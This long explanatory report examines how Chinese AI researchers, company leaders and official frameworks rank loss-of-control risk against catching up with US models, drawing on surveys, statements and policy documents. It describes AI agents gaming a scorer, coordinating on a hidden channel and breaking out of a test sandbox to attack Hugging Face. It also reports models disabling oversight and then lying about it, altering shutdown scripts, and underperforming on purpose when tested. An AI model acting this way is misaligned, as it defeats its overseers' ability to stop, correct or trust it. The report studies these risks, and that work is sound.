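# Why Chinese AI researchers and officials rank loss of control below catching up with US models

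## Loss of control, and who decides about AI in China

Loss of control is a situation in which people can no longer correct, stop or contain an AI system that acts against their intentions. Alan Turing, I. J. Good and Norbert Wiener all voiced this worry when computers were new. Governments took it up only in the 2020s, once companies began to offer systems that write software, use tools and carry out long tasks with little supervision. The United States and China lead the development of such systems. A common view, which is partly right, holds that Americans in the field argue over whether AI might escape human control, while their Chinese colleagues regard this as a real but distant or manageable problem and worry much more about catching up with American models. How accurate this is depends on which Chinese scientist, company or official one has in mind, and on what each of them means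 by "safety".

### What the term covers

Definitions of loss of control differ in how severe the failure must be. *International AI Safety Report 2026* (Bengio, Clare and colleagues, 2026), for which China and many other countries nominated advisers, defines it as AI systems operating outside anyone's control, where regaining control is impossible or extremely costly. The European Union's code of practice for general-purpose AI has a lower threshold, which *STAMP/STPA Informed Characterization of Factors Leading to Loss of Control* (2025) quotes as "humans losing the ability to reliably direct, modify, or shut down a model". A company that could not control its system for a few days might meet the European definition but fall well short of the other.

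Misuse differs from loss of control because the system follows its user's instructions, as when a swindler has a chatbot write scam letters. In an ordinary accident, a model fails at its task, for example by inventing a legal precedent or writing faulty code, but its owner can still notice and fix the problem. Much of Chinese AI regulation deals with harmful content, which concerns what a system outputs and who reads it. A chatbot that insults its user or produces a forbidden political opinion can still be under control in the sense that its operator can switch it off. Misuse and loss of control can overlap, since a person could deliberately instruct a system to escape oversight, but Bengio and colleagues describe the more common concern as a system that does so without being asked.

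### Why some researchers expect it

The argument starts from companies' desire for AI systems that can pursue a goal through many steps and cope with obstacles, since these do more useful work than systems that only answer questions. Developers train such a system by rewarding some behaviour, rather than writing its goals into code, and they cannot fully predict what it will learn.

Bengio and colleagues describe two ways this goes wrong. Sometimes the reward is a poor stand-in for what the developers wanted. In one experiment, human feedback made AI systems better at convincing evaluators that their answers were correct, but no better at answering correctly. In other cases, the model learns the wrong goal from its training. Researchers trained an agent to collect a coin that was always in the same place. When they moved the coin, the agent ignored it and went to the old spot. AI researchers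 call a system "misaligned" when its goals conflict with what people intended.

A misaligned agent in a coin-collecting game harms nobody, but a more capable one might resist correction, because an agent cannot reach its goal, whatever the goal is, if someone switches it off or retrains it first. It could resist without fearing death or being hostile to people. If it were also good at concealing its actions, copying itself to other machines or holding off attempts to stop it, people might notice too late. Much would depend on what they had connected it to, since an agent with access to cloud computers and permission to run code has ways to do these things that a customer-service chatbot lacks.

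Laboratory evidence supports the claim about obstruction, but it is weaker than it first sounds. When researchers told models to achieve a goal "at all costs", the models disabled a simulated oversight mechanism and then made false statements about having done so. The instruction invited such behaviour, and Bengio and colleagues add that models which behave this way in experiments typically fail in basic ways or get caught. In February 2026 they judged that AI systems showed early signs of the relevant capabilities, at levels too low to bring about loss of control. Some experts think the systems will never acquire those capabilities, or that monitoring will catch dangerous behaviour in time; others consider human extinction a plausible outcome. An October 2026 review, *Assessing the Empirical Evidence for Loss of Control from Agentic General-Purpose AI*, found only "weak plausibility" for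 loss-of-control scenarios and cited this as a reason to keep monitoring the component capabilities. Many people outside China also doubt the argument, so doubt alone cannot be what sets China apart.

Artificial general intelligence (AGI) is AI that can do most intellectual work about as well as people. The exact threshold varies by speaker; Bengio and colleagues put it at human level or above on all or almost all cognitive tasks. Superintelligence is AI far more capable than the best humans in nearly every field. Recursive self-improvement means that AI systems do the research that produces better AI systems, which then do that research better. If each round went faster than the last, this could lead to an intelligence explosion, a very fast rise in capability that would leave people little time to find the faults in one generation before the next arrived. An open-weight model is one whose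 trained parameters anyone can download, run and modify. This matters for control because the developer cannot recall the copies, and most of the leading Chinese models are open-weight.

### The Hugging Face incident

The argument gained a real example in July 2026, when OpenAI, the American company behind ChatGPT, was testing the hacking skills of several of its models in what it believed to be an isolated environment. Agents running on those models reached the internet and broke into Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and datasets. The attack peaked between 11 and 13 July, according to *OpenAI, independent firms publish reports on rogue AI attack on Hugging Face* (Forlini, 2026). Hugging Face disclosed it on 16 July, but OpenAI did not find evidence that its own agents were responsible until 20 July.

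OpenAI asked two independent research organisations, METR and Redwood Research, to examine what the agents had done. They found that about 1,200 agents had exchanged messages on an improvised channel and that about 700 of these later took part in the attack on Hugging Face. OpenAI had not intended any of this. The test included tasks that may have been impossible to solve, and by the time of the attack the agents had found a way to fake solutions. METR and Redwood concluded that the agents attacked mainly to learn how the automatic scorer worked, so they could get the fakes past it.

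Whether this counts as loss of control depends on the definition. OpenAI identified the agents within days, so the episode does not fit a definition that requires control to be impossible or ruinously expensive to regain. It is closer to the European wording, because OpenAI's monitoring failed to alert its staff, and the company can hardly direct or shut down what it does not know about. The episode is also a clear example of the training failure the argument describes, because the agents pursued the score instead of the skill it was meant to measure.

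Hugging Face analysed the attack with GLM-5.2, an open-weight model from the Beijing company Zhipu, because leading American models refused to process the data, Geo News reported in *OpenAI AI models went rogue during testing, triggering 'unprecedented' breach* (2026). Chinese developers promote open-weight models partly by arguing that security teams can inspect and adapt them for defence, according to The Straits Times in *How China is preparing for the risk of AI escaping human control* (2026). A reader could conclude from the same week's events that developers are losing control of frontier AI, or that American companies are careless and Chinese openness is useful.

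### Anquan, or safety and security

Chinese uses one word, anquan (安全), for both "safety" and "security", which makes it harder to tell how Chinese institutions rank this risk. English speakers in the field tend to use "AI safety" for the danger that a system itself does harm, and "security" for protection against hackers, spies and enemies. Sheehan (2024), an analyst at the Carnegie Endowment for International Peace in Washington, writes "safety/security" in *China's Views on AI Safety Are Changing* wherever the context does not make clear which is meant.

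Senior leaders of the Chinese Communist Party have called for years for AI to be "safe/secure, reliable and controllable". An engineer could take this to mean that systems should do what their operators intend and that people should be able to stop them. An official could equally take it to mean that China's AI should withstand foreign interference and stay under Chinese command. Sheehan judged from the context that the leaders meant national security and sovereign control. A foreign reader who saw only the English words "safe and controllable" would probably assume the engineer's meaning.

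Translators also render the same word differently in regulation. The Carnegie Endowment (2025) calls one technical standard for generative AI "Basic Security Requirements", while CSET, a research centre at Georgetown University, translates it as "Basic Safety Requirements". The standard covers more than 30 risks, including algorithmic bias, leaks of personal data and copyright infringement, as well as how a chatbot should answer questions about China's political system. In the March 2025 version, violations of "core socialist values" come first on the list, and developers must keep a bank of at least 2,000 test questions and refresh it every month. China Media Project, a research group that studies Chinese media and propaganda, concluded from this that Western observers who see Chinese and international ideas of AI safety converging are largely misreading the word.

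That conclusion holds for what a company had to prove before it launched a chatbot in China, but it does not show that Chinese officials ignore loss of control. In 2026 Sheehan reported in *Who should the U.S. Talk to in China on AI?* that the regulator behind these standards had widened its attention over about two years from political content to other dangers, including loss of human control. So counting how often Chinese texts mention AI anquan reveals almost nothing about where loss of control ranks. Even the phrase "human control" can refer to preventing misuse. In October 2026 China's Commerce Ministry defended proposed export restrictions on powerful AI models partly as a way to "ensure that AI remains under human control", but the danger its spokesperson described was hostile people using the models to attack critical infrastructure, as The Straits Times reported in *China plans AI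 export curbs to exert control over key tech*.

### Who builds, who advises and who decides

Companies build nearly all the Chinese models that foreigners have heard of. DeepSeek became famous in early 2025, when its R1 model came close to the American frontier. Alibaba, the e-commerce and cloud group, develops the Qwen models, Zhipu (known abroad as Z.ai) develops the GLM series, and Moonshot develops the Kimi series. Tencent and Huawei are much larger technology groups that sell AI through their cloud services, among other things. Brookings' *China is running multiple AI races* says these companies compete on efficiency, number of users and getting AI into phones, cars and robots. Except for DeepSeek's founder Liang Wenfeng and Alibaba's chief executive Eddie Wu, their leaders talk less about AGI than their American counterparts do. Qian's *Why the US May Never Feel Comfortable Pacing*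 says their models have stayed some months behind the best American ones on general tests of capability.

Much of the Chinese discussion of loss of control happens in state-backed laboratories and universities, outside these companies. In June 2023, the Beijing Academy of Artificial Intelligence held a full-day forum on frontier AI safety with Chinese and Western scientists. Shanghai AI Laboratory, directed by Zhou Bowen, is one of the country's most prolific producers of technical safety research. Tsinghua University has Andrew Yao, a Turing Award winner and perhaps China's most respected computer scientist, and Xue Lan, an influential technology policy scholar. Gao Wen, a dean at Peking University and the director of another large laboratory, has led a study session on AI for the Politburo, the Party's top leadership body. As of 2024, he was the only scientist to have done so, according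 to Sheehan.

These people have more influence than their American equivalents. In the United States, company executives often dominate the debate on AI policy. Chinese business leaders are less willing to argue in public and have less freedom to do so, and the government fills its advisory bodies with academics. Logogram's *What do Chinese scientists think about risks from AI?* points out that not all policy comes from Xi Jinping, and that Beijing does not fully control the companies either.

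The Cyberspace Administration of China (CAC) writes and enforces most of the binding rules on AI, and companies must register a model with it before offering the model to the public. The National Development and Reform Commission (NDRC), the economic planning agency, coordinates AI policy across ministries, though Sheehan cautions that outsiders cannot tell how well this works. The Ministry of Science and Technology advises the leadership on where the science is heading. CnAISDA, the network of institutions that China presents as its counterpart to foreign AI safety institutes, has no clear powers beyond those of its members. The Party has authority over all of these bodies. The CAC, for instance, serves as the office of a Party commission chaired by Cai Qi, Xi's chief of staff.

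Scholars and companies helped soften China's 2023 rules on generative AI. The CAC's April draft required developers to guarantee the truth and accuracy of all training data and outputs, which no developer could have done. Scholars held roundtables and published proposals for softer wording, and Baidu and other firms quietly lobbied for the same thing. The final text, released in July, adopted many of the changes. The NDRC signed it directly after the CAC and ahead of five other bodies. Signature order is one measure of bureaucratic rank in China, so the Carnegie Endowment reads this as a sign that the economic planners had gained influence. The leadership already wanted to catch up with ChatGPT at the time, so the episode does not show whether the same experts could persuade the regulator to adopt a costly precaution.

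Four groups seem to have roughly separate roles in dealing with loss of control. Companies decide how much to test for the danger, as long as no rule requires them to test. Scientists can warn officials about it. The CAC could make such tests a condition of release, and only the Party leadership could decide that the country should slow down. Sheehan also notes that the Chinese figures best placed to talk with Americans often have little real power, and that those with power seldom have the experience or the desire to talk. Foreign impressions of Chinese opinion therefore come largely from the advisers.

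### The question

Gao Wen puts development first but does not dismiss loss of control. In 2021 he and his co-authors wrote that if an AGI improved itself into an intelligence explosion, the "default result will inevitably be catastrophic" without sufficient countermeasures. In December 2026, at a forum in Hong Kong, he responded to calls from the heads of Anthropic and OpenAI to slow AI down. He said that development comes first and that regulators should restrict only systems that can change their own goals or exceed the limits of their design, as 72news.ru reported in *Китайские эксперты отвергли призывы Запада замедлить развитие ИИ* (2026), relaying the South China Morning Post. The system he feared in 2021 is the kind he would still restrict. Xue Lan, who moderated the forum, said that recursive self-improvement had already begun, according to DonanımHaber's *Çinli uzmanlar, OpenAI ve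 Anthropic'in yapay zekâyı yavaşlatma çağrısına karşı çıktı*.

The government's position is similarly mixed. In September 2026 China's minister of state security published an essay on six principal risks from AI, including a threat to the country's political regime, while Beijing rejected American calls to slow development (Rao, 2026, *Beijing issues AI warnings but rejects US calls to slow development*). The Straits Times reported the same week that Chinese policymakers had been preparing for some of the dangers Anthropic's researchers were warning about.

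Few of the relevant researchers and officials, then, say that AI cannot escape human control. The dispute is about whether they rank this danger below the gap with American models when the two compete for money, talent and political attention, which of them do so, and why.

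## What Chinese researchers and company leaders say about the risk

Nobody appears to have published a survey of Chinese AI researchers' views on loss of control, or of how they rank it against the gap with American models. The claim that they put catching up first therefore rests on surveys of other groups and on public statements by prominent people. In the surveys, Chinese students and the Chinese public seem fairly relaxed about AI, but several of the country's best-known computer scientists have warned of catastrophe.

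### Surveys of students, researchers and the public

The most detailed survey covers students. In April 2024 Corvino and Li (2024), in *Survey: How Do Elite Chinese Students Feel About the Risks of AI?*, questioned 510 students at Tsinghua University and 518 at Peking University, China's two most prestigious universities. They recruited through online forums open only to current students and paid each respondent up to 20 yuan. Eighty percent of respondents agreed that AI would do more good than harm. When asked whether AI could threaten human existence, 17% agreed and 64% disagreed. The students ranked misaligned AI last among possible causes of human extinction, behind nuclear war, natural disasters, climate change and pandemics.

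American adults also put AI last when the research group Rethink Priorities asked them a nearly identical question, so this result supports the common view less strongly than it seems to. The students also placed existential risk fairly high among the dangers of AI itself. It came third, after surveillance and misinformation, when Corvino and Li added up the full rankings, and second, after surveillance, when they counted only first choices. These answers are compatible, because a student can think AI less likely than nuclear war to kill everyone and still count extinction among the worst things AI might do.

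Students and Americans differed more clearly on what to do. Among the students, 35% supported a worldwide pause of at least six months on large AI systems and 43% opposed it. American polls from about a year earlier had found between 51% and 61% in favour, depending on the wording. Yet 85% of the students wanted their government to regulate AI, and 60.7% thought AI would not be developed safely without cooperation between China and the United States, so they seem to have wanted supervision more than delay. The survey and polls predate DeepSeek's R1 model and the Hugging Face incident. Elite students also don't represent the people who build AI, though some of them probably work in the field by now.

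Surveys of working researchers have not shown what their Chinese respondents think. For *What are AI researchers worried about?*, O'Donovan, Gurakan and colleagues (2026) emailed almost 100,000 people who had recently posted AI papers online, and analysed 4,260 responses from June and July 2024. Of those who named the country where they worked, 8%, or about 300 people, named China. The published results do not report their answers separately. The questionnaire was only in English, so it would have missed Chinese researchers who work mainly in Chinese, who have perhaps had less contact with Western arguments about AI risk.

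The pooled answers are still useful as a baseline. When O'Donovan and colleagues asked researchers what worried them most about AI, 3.4% of the answers concerned existential risk and 4.0% concerned alignment and control. Malicious use (10.6%) and misinformation (8.8%) were more common answers. About 87% of respondents thought that AI's benefits outweighed or balanced its risks. So a Chinese researcher who likes AI on the whole and worries mainly about its misuse would be typical of the field, in which Americans were the largest national group.

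How much concern a survey finds depends heavily on the question. AI Impacts, a research group, asked for the probability that AI would cause human extinction or a "similarly permanent and severe disempowerment" of the species. Half the respondents to its third survey said 5% or more, according to Scientific American's *AI Survey Exaggerates Apocalyptic Risks*. Thomas Dietterich, a former president of the main American association of AI researchers, declined to take part because he thought many of the questions presupposed an existential threat. The question O'Donovan and colleagues asked tends to produce lower figures, since someone who puts extinction at 5% might well name misuse as the greatest worry. Responsible AI UK's *Are AI researchers concerned about the existential threat of AI?* notes that the survey's 3% figure excludes a larger group who worried about control or alignment. The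 AI Impacts figure also pools researchers from many countries. A survey of Chinese researchers alone could probably produce an alarming or a reassuring number, depending on which of these two questions it used.

Differences between countries are much larger among the general public. The New York Times' *Where Are China's A.I. Doomers?* (2026) reported that in a 2025 KPMG survey of 47 countries, 69% of people in China said the benefits of AI outweighed the risks, against 35% of Americans. A 2022 Ipsos poll with different wording found 78% and 35%. The newspaper's interviewees attributed the optimism partly to the free, useful AI products that Chinese people encounter every day, and partly to decades in which living standards rose as new technology arrived. The article also reported that officials may be silencing pessimists.

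Optimism about AI in general is weak evidence of how people view loss of control, because a person can expect large benefits and still think the systems might escape. Brian Tse, who runs Concordia AI, a Beijing organisation that promotes AI safety, described a more relevant survey in *Chinese AI*, an interview on the podcast The Cognitive Revolution. The survey was from after the launch of ChatGPT, and its Chinese respondents accepted that AGI could pose an existential risk but wanted it developed anyway because they thought the risk largely controllable. Americans ascribe almost exactly this attitude to Chinese researchers, but the respondents were members of the public, and Tse called the available samples limited.

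### The spread of opinion among Western experts

People who contrast China with the West often have the most worried Americans in mind. Roman Yampolskiy, an AI safety scientist, has put the chance of an AI catastrophe at 99%, according to Axios' *Here's how AI could kill us all* (2026). Yann LeCun, a Turing Award winner, believes it is effectively zero. Some such estimates cover only extinction, while others include the collapse of civilisation or humanity's loss of control over society, so two experts who give the same figure may still disagree. *The Singapore Consensus on Global AI Safety Research Priorities* (2025), an international research agenda, notes that experts have no consensus on how likely loss of control is.

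For *Why do Experts Disagree on Existential Risk and P(doom)?*, Field (2025) surveyed 111 people with research or professional experience in machine learning, recruited mostly from authors at NeurIPS, a leading international conference. Their answers fell into two clusters. One group saw AI as a tool that people can control, expected future systems to have no goals of their own and thought the catastrophic risks overstated. The other expected advanced systems to develop drives towards self-preservation and control. Although 77% of all respondents agreed that technical researchers should be concerned about catastrophic risks, 43% thought such risks overstated, and 35% agreed that "We can always just turn off our AIs if they behave badly".

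That last belief often features in accounts of how China differs. The Straits Times' *The surprising reasons China is sceptical of AI safety calls* (2026), a republished New York Times report, contrasts Silicon Valley's fear of an unstoppable AI with the simple way Beijing could respond, by pulling the plug, blacking out the internet and detaining the people responsible. Few democracies could black out the internet or detain people in this way, but about a third of Field's experts had confidence in pulling the plug.

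Field also found that the least concerned respondents were the least familiar with the ideas behind the concern. Across the whole sample, 63% had at most heard of "instrumental convergence", the argument that capable agents will resist being switched off. He concluded that explaining these ideas better might narrow the disagreement. I doubt the correlation is enough to support that conclusion.

People who find the danger implausible have little reason to read about it. Most of the safety researchers in the sample came from a single AI safety fellowship. The response rate was 10%, so people with strong views may also be overrepresented.

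Logogram calls the assumption that China has no conversation about AI risk "quite silly" and points out that many researchers, especially younger ones, follow the international debate on X. Several senior researchers were writing about the problem before ChatGPT existed. This is evidence against applying Field's finding to China and concluding that Chinese scientists worry less because they know less.

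### The scientists who warn

In a 2021 paper, Gao Wen and his co-authors warned of a catastrophic intelligence explosion. The paper was one of the earliest substantial Chinese discussions of AGI, and its co-authors included Huang Tiejun, a Peking University professor who chairs the Beijing Academy of Artificial Intelligence. They traced the danger to models that nobody can interpret, unreliable algorithms and hardware, and what they called the "uncontrollability of consciousness". To address it, they proposed working to understand AI systems better, developing methods of alignment and control, and setting common standards for how developers build and train them.

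Logogram sees much in common with Western research here, but also a good deal of confusion. The paper recommends evolutionary algorithms, which improve a program by repeated variation and selection, as a feasible way to give AGI human values. In the next paragraph, it calls this extremely difficult and concludes that only a simulation of the whole human brain would work. The authors clearly saw the problem but had no worked-out plan for it.

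Huang's emphasis has shifted. In 2015 he hoped that a machine "superbrain" would be less narrow-minded than humanity, though he admitted that people might meet devils instead of angels. In 2023 he signed the open letter from the Future of Life Institute, an American non-profit, that called for a six-month pause on models more powerful than GPT-4. By mid-2025 he was arguing that nobody should blunt a spear because it is too sharp, and that the right response is to build stronger shields. He gave no sign of regretting his signature. Like Gao, he takes the danger seriously but would rather strengthen defences than slow development.

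Zeng Yi of the Chinese Academy of Sciences has gone further than either. He told the United Nations Security Council in July 2023 that AI carried a risk of human extinction in both the short and the long term. In April 2026, on a panel with US Senator Bernie Sanders, he said that no one has scientific evidence that superintelligence can be kept safe enough, or a practical way to do it. According to MIRI's *Promising Signals on AI Governance from China* (2026), Zeng signed both the 2023 pause letter and the Center for AI Safety's statement that reducing the risk of extinction from AI should be a global priority. His reasoning is partly moral. He has said that a superintelligence may see people as people see ants, and asked why it should treat humans kindly if humans do not treat other living things that way.

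Andrew Yao warned in June 2025 that large models will deceive people once they become intelligent enough, and called for attention to existential risks. Ya-Qin Zhang, who directs Tsinghua's Institute for AI Industry Research, compared AI to nuclear technology in 2023 and said that, given the choice, humanity might have done best never to discover uranium and radium. Both men and HongJiang Zhang, then chairman of the Beijing Academy, signed the 2024 statement of the International Dialogues on AI Safety, a series of meetings between Chinese and Western scientists. The signatories declared that unsafe AI may pose "catastrophic or even existential risks to humanity within our lifetimes" and named loss of control as one of the causes. *US-China perspectives on extreme AI risks and global governance* (Wasil and Durgin, 2024) lists the three men among the statement's major signatories.

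Zhou Bowen of Shanghai AI Laboratory argues that safety and capability should advance equally. His "AI-45° Law" is named for the 45-degree line this would produce on a graph of one against the other. A laboratory could follow the rule by slowing its work on capability, but Zhou has emphasised speeding up work on safety. He also wants developers to build safety in from the start instead of adding it to a finished model. However, Logogram finds that the basic training of SafeWork-R1, a model meant to embody this approach, does not obviously differ from that of other leading models.

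Zhang Bo of Tsinghua, one of the founders of the field in China, said in 2022 that "we have already lost control while machines' intelligence remains so rudimentary". He was talking about how hard neural networks are to control, and had in mind harms like deepfake fraud, so he meant loss of control in a weaker sense than Zeng does. But he has said elsewhere that people will lose control of machines that surpass them in intelligence, and that such machines need restrictions. He is also chief scientist of RealAI, which sells AI security products, so he has some commercial reason to stress the danger. Logogram's profile records that Huang signed the pause letter but doesn't mention Zhou or Zhang signing it.

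These scientists are eminent, but nobody knows how many of their colleagues agree with them. Wasil and Durgin searched for Chinese terms such as "existential risk" and deliberately collected statements that acknowledged extreme dangers. They describe the scholars who voice existential concerns as an influential minority. MIRI, an American institute that has long warned about superintelligence, selected its quotations to show that China is willing to coordinate. These collections prove that the warnings exist, but they don't measure how many scientists disagree or have never given the matter much thought. Interest in the topic has spread beyond a few famous scientists, though. Tse's organisation counted about 31 Chinese groups that had published several papers on AI safety, and Yang (2026) led a Fudan University report, *Risk Transformation and Ethical Responses in the Age of ASI*, for that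 summer's World Artificial Intelligence Conference.

### What company leaders say

The common view fits the founders of Chinese AI companies much better. In *China is scared of AI* (September 2026), Chan observes that they do not warn, as Sam Altman of OpenAI did in 2015, that superhuman AI is "probably the greatest threat to the continued existence of humanity". He says this idea is not part of Chinese tech culture, and that the companies are trying to move faster to narrow the gap with American models. He attributes the founders' calm mainly to a belief that runaway self-improvement is still far off.

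Companies that say nothing about extinction may still distrust their own systems. A recent DeepSeek paper, co-written by the company's founder, Liang Wenfeng, warns that the behaviour of AI agents can be "untrustworthy", according to *What happens when Chinese AI goes rogue?*, a column in The Korea Times by Catherine Thorbecke of Bloomberg. The word could describe an agent that makes mistakes, one that an outsider has hijacked or one that works against its user. Engineers can respond to all of these by giving agents fewer permissions and watching them more closely, whether or not they have an opinion about human extinction.

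Thorbecke also reports that, according to the American company Frontier Security, Moonshot's Kimi K3 exploited a loophole in its isolated test environment during cybersecurity testing. Chinese developers therefore have some reason to worry about their own products. Even so, Eric Xu, Huawei's rotating chairman, wondered aloud whether Chinese AI was advanced enough to face the kind of risk that American companies were debating. Outsiders say that Chinese industry puts catching up with US models ahead of preventing loss of control, and Xu's remark comes closer to stating that priority than anything in Thorbecke's description of the DeepSeek paper.

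### How far to trust these statements

Foreign reports sometimes claim more than their interviews support. Will Knight wrote WIRED's *I Met With China's Top AI Experts. They're Freaking Out, Too* about a large conference that the Beijing Academy hosted in June 2026. The Greek site hashmag.gr republished the article in translation. Attending the conference persuaded Knight that China and the United States would both lose if AI development were too fast and careless. But the article's most dramatic line, that AI does not need a Chernobyl moment, came from Stephen Casper of the Massachusetts Institute of Technology, who spoke by video. The only Chinese expert Knight quoted was Lin Yun, a computer security researcher in Shanghai, who sounds concerned about cyberattacks but not panicked. Lin expected hackers to have the advantage for a while and defenders to recover it later, and he wanted countries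 to share what they know about the risks.

The opposite error is at least as common. In *How China Thinks About AI*, Thompson (2026) recalls that people in the American AI industry often told him they were no experts on China, then defended a strategy that depended on what China would do. He also notes that several AI experts long insisted China was not "AGI-pilled" (convinced that AGI is coming and will matter enormously). A foreigner who listened only to company founders might agree with those experts, but would get a very different impression from meeting only Zeng and Yao.

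Political limits on speech make both the warnings and the silences harder to interpret. Prominent Chinese scientists generally avoid contradicting Party policy, and some repeat messages that officials have given them. But they have considerable freedom to speak where the leadership has not settled on a position. Logogram doubts that the warnings are a show for foreigners, because most of those it examined were in Chinese, for Chinese audiences, and were not promoted abroad. Some speakers may still want to look like far-sighted members of a global elite. Logogram considers that motive most likely in people who took up the subject recently and have said little of substance about it, a description that hardly fits Huang or Zhang.

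Translation can change what a warning seems to be about. Corvino and Li replaced "transformative AI" in their questionnaire with the Chinese for "frontier AI", which is more familiar but suggests today's best models more than a future upheaval. Zhang Bo warns of catastrophe if AI develops "subjective consciousness". Logogram takes this to mean a system with lasting goals of its own, an understanding of its situation and the ability to plan, though an English reader is likely to think of machines with feelings. Logogram's reading is close to what Western researchers mean when they warn about misaligned agents.

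## What Chinese official documents say about loss of control

Since September 2024, Chinese official documents have included warnings much like those of Gao, Zeng and Yao, and the wording has become stronger. How much these warnings matter depends on who issued each document and whether it is binding, and the strongest warnings tend to appear in non-binding documents.

### How much authority each kind of text has

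Companies must follow laws and regulations, such as the 2023 rules on generative AI, and a regulator can punish those that don't. A governance framework is much weaker. It lists the risks its drafters consider important and ways companies and officials might reduce them, but no regulator can fine a company merely for ignoring it.

Frameworks matter mainly because other bodies later base standards and rules on them. OhmyNews' *중국의 섬뜩한 AI 위험 경고, 우리는 무엇을*, a South Korean comparison of national AI policies, describes how frameworks shape national standards, which in turn shape more detailed rules for each industry that companies work from. A standard gains real force when the CAC checks compliance before allowing a product onto the market, as it does with chatbots.

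Officials treat a speech by Xi Jinping as the line to follow and copy its phrases into their own documents, though it is not law either. *Qiushi*, the Party's theory journal, is harder to interpret because outsiders often cannot tell whether an article explains a position the leadership has settled or argues one side of an ongoing debate.

### The frameworks of 2024 and 2025

The first official text to describe loss of control explicitly was the AI Safety Governance Framework, released on 9 September 2024. National Technical Committee 260 on Cybersecurity (TC260), which belongs to China's national standards administration, wrote and released it under the guidance of the CAC. According to the introduction in *AI Safety Governance Framework (Version 1.0)* (2024) from SESEC, a European project that follows Chinese standards, the committee wanted to promote consensus among governments, international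 organisations, companies and researchers. It therefore had both foreign and Chinese readers in mind.

The document said nobody could rule out a future AI that obtains outside resources on its own, copies itself, becomes self-aware and seeks power, and so competes with humans for control, The Straits Times reported. "Cannot rule out" is about the mildest warning an official text can give. Still, the scenario is recognisably the one Western safety researchers had described, and it does not concern forbidden political content.

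In 2025 the government's national emergency plan listed AI incidents in the same category as earthquakes and epidemics, which suggests that some officials thought AI could cause a disaster on that scale. The plan doesn't make clear what kind of disaster they had in mind. Anquan means both safety and security, so an AI anquan incident could be a hacked power grid or a system that nobody can stop. In Chinese official usage, emergency response also includes prevention and early detection, so the listing gives government offices a reason to watch for AI incidents before they happen, but it doesn't specify what developers should test.

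TC260 released version 2.0 on 15 September 2025. It worked with research organisations and leading companies, according to *AI Guideline for Global Collaboration, Risk Management* (Lin, 2025) in the state-run Science and Technology Daily. The new version added the risk of a sudden, unexpectedly large "leap" in intelligence, after which an AI might gather resources, copy itself and seek power. Such a leap would be especially difficult for regulators, who normally adjust their rules as problems appear and would have little time to do so.

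Version 2.0 also made "trusted application, preventing loss of control" one of its governing principles. A later expert commentary on the CAC's website explained that this principle was meant to guard against risks to human survival and mentioned a possible "AI breaking loose". The principle seems to me more important than the new scenario, because people writing standards on other subjects can appeal to it, while a scenario can go unread in a long list of risks. *How China Views AI Risks and What to do About Them* (Sheehan and Singer, 2025) called TC260 China's most influential AI standards body and saw growing concern in the new version about loss of control and the abuse of open-source models.

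### Xi's speech of July 2026

Xi discussed loss of control when he opened the World Artificial Intelligence Conference (WAIC) in Shanghai on 17 July 2026. He said AI should "always remain under human control". In the English text that MIRI quotes, he also called on governments to "constantly refine measures to forestall loss of control", because AI was advancing at a staggering speed. The measures he listed were laws and regulations, technical monitoring, early warning and emergency response.

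Much of Xi's speech was familiar from 2025, when he asked for monitoring, early warning and emergency response to keep AI "safe, reliable and controllable". Sheehan read "controllable" in such phrases as sovereign control. "Forestall loss of control" is harder to read that way, but Xi spoke of preventing abuse and malicious use in the same passage, so the speech could still be partly about people misusing AI.

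Xi also compared AI to a *qianlima*, a legendary horse that can cover a thousand li in a day, and said it should run both fast and steadily. Two days later, *让人工智能这匹千里马既跑得快又跑得稳* (2026), a commentary on *Qiushi*'s website, expanded on the comparison. It said that steadiness without speed is stagnation and that speed without steadiness is recklessness. Its examples of unsteadiness were biased algorithms, information bubbles, misused data and wider gaps in development. They did not include AI escaping its operators' control, even though Xi had just spoken about it.

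By 24 July, OpenAI had disclosed that its agents had broken into Hugging Face, and the same website published a very different piece. Zhong Yan (2026), in *谁来背人工智能可能失控这口“锅”？*, wrote that something people had long worried about had finally happened. The article explains Nick Bostrom's thought experiment about an AI that turns the whole Earth into paperclips because it has no other goal. It then points out that even if every sentence a model produces is safe, an agent's hundreds or thousands of small actions can add up to something its designers never imagined.

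Zhong reported that Geoffrey Hinton put the chance of AI escaping control completely at 10% to 20%, while Yann LeCun thought such fears projected human behaviour onto machines. Zhong concluded that more and more people regard loss of control as a real risk, but argued that people should on no account refuse to develop AI and should instead speed up its governance as they develop it. Zhong also blamed the incident on American policy, calling it market-led and inattentive to safety. A website commentary has less standing than an article in the journal itself, so these two pieces mainly show which arguments the editors found acceptable that week.

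### Version 3.0 of the framework

TC260 released version 3.0 on 14 September 2026, at the opening of the national cybersecurity week. The release notice, 新华网 (Xinhua), *《人工智能安全治理框架3.0》发布* (2026), lists the CAC's data and technology centre and the Chinese Academy of Cyberspace Studies among the drafting bodies. OhmyNews counts 26 participating institutes, universities and companies. Because the regulator's own specialists helped write the framework, it carries more weight than an ordinary committee paper, but it is not binding.

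The preface to TC260's *AI Safety Governance Framework 3.0* (2026) says that AI already shows a "self-accelerating trend", as models optimise their own learning and improve themselves recursively. It says people should be alert to whether the speed and direction of this change will go beyond what humans can foresee and control. The scenarios in versions 1.0 and 2.0 concerned future AI, but version 3.0 describes recursive self-improvement as having already begun.

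The drafters also copied Xi closely. Their principle on preventing loss of control now includes his list of laws, monitoring, early warning and emergency response, and ends with his demand that AI always remain under human control. The speech and the framework are therefore not independent signs of concern. They show how a leader's wording enters the documents that standards writers use, in this case within two months.

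More interesting are the examples. Under the heading of models that behave in unexpected ways, TC260 cites industry reports of three things:

- Some models refused a user's order to shut down and carried on with the task, for instance by altering or disabling the shutdown script.
- Others noticed that they were in a test and deliberately did worse, or hid what they had done, to get a more favourable result.
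- Models trying to raise their test scores broke out of an isolated environment and into real outside systems, which matches the Hugging Face incident, though the drafters do not name OpenAI.

The drafters concluded that such behaviour makes a model harder to control and interrupt, and tests of its safety harder to trust. Much of this passage resembles what Western safety researchers write. However, it relies on industry reports, so it does not show whether Chinese regulators have looked for the same behaviour in Chinese models.

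The framework sorts risks into three groups. "Inherent" risks come from faults in the technology, "application" risks from its use, and "derivative" risks from its wider effects on society and nature. The framework lists refusal to shut down as an inherent risk, alongside invented facts and weak safety training. It lists agents that decide on their own to carry out cyberattacks as an application risk, and AI that escapes human control altogether as a derivative one. This separates problems that many Western writers present as one escalating danger, and makes them the work of different engineers and officials. The separation fits the view that loss of control is serious but manageable, although it may only be a convenient way to organize the list.

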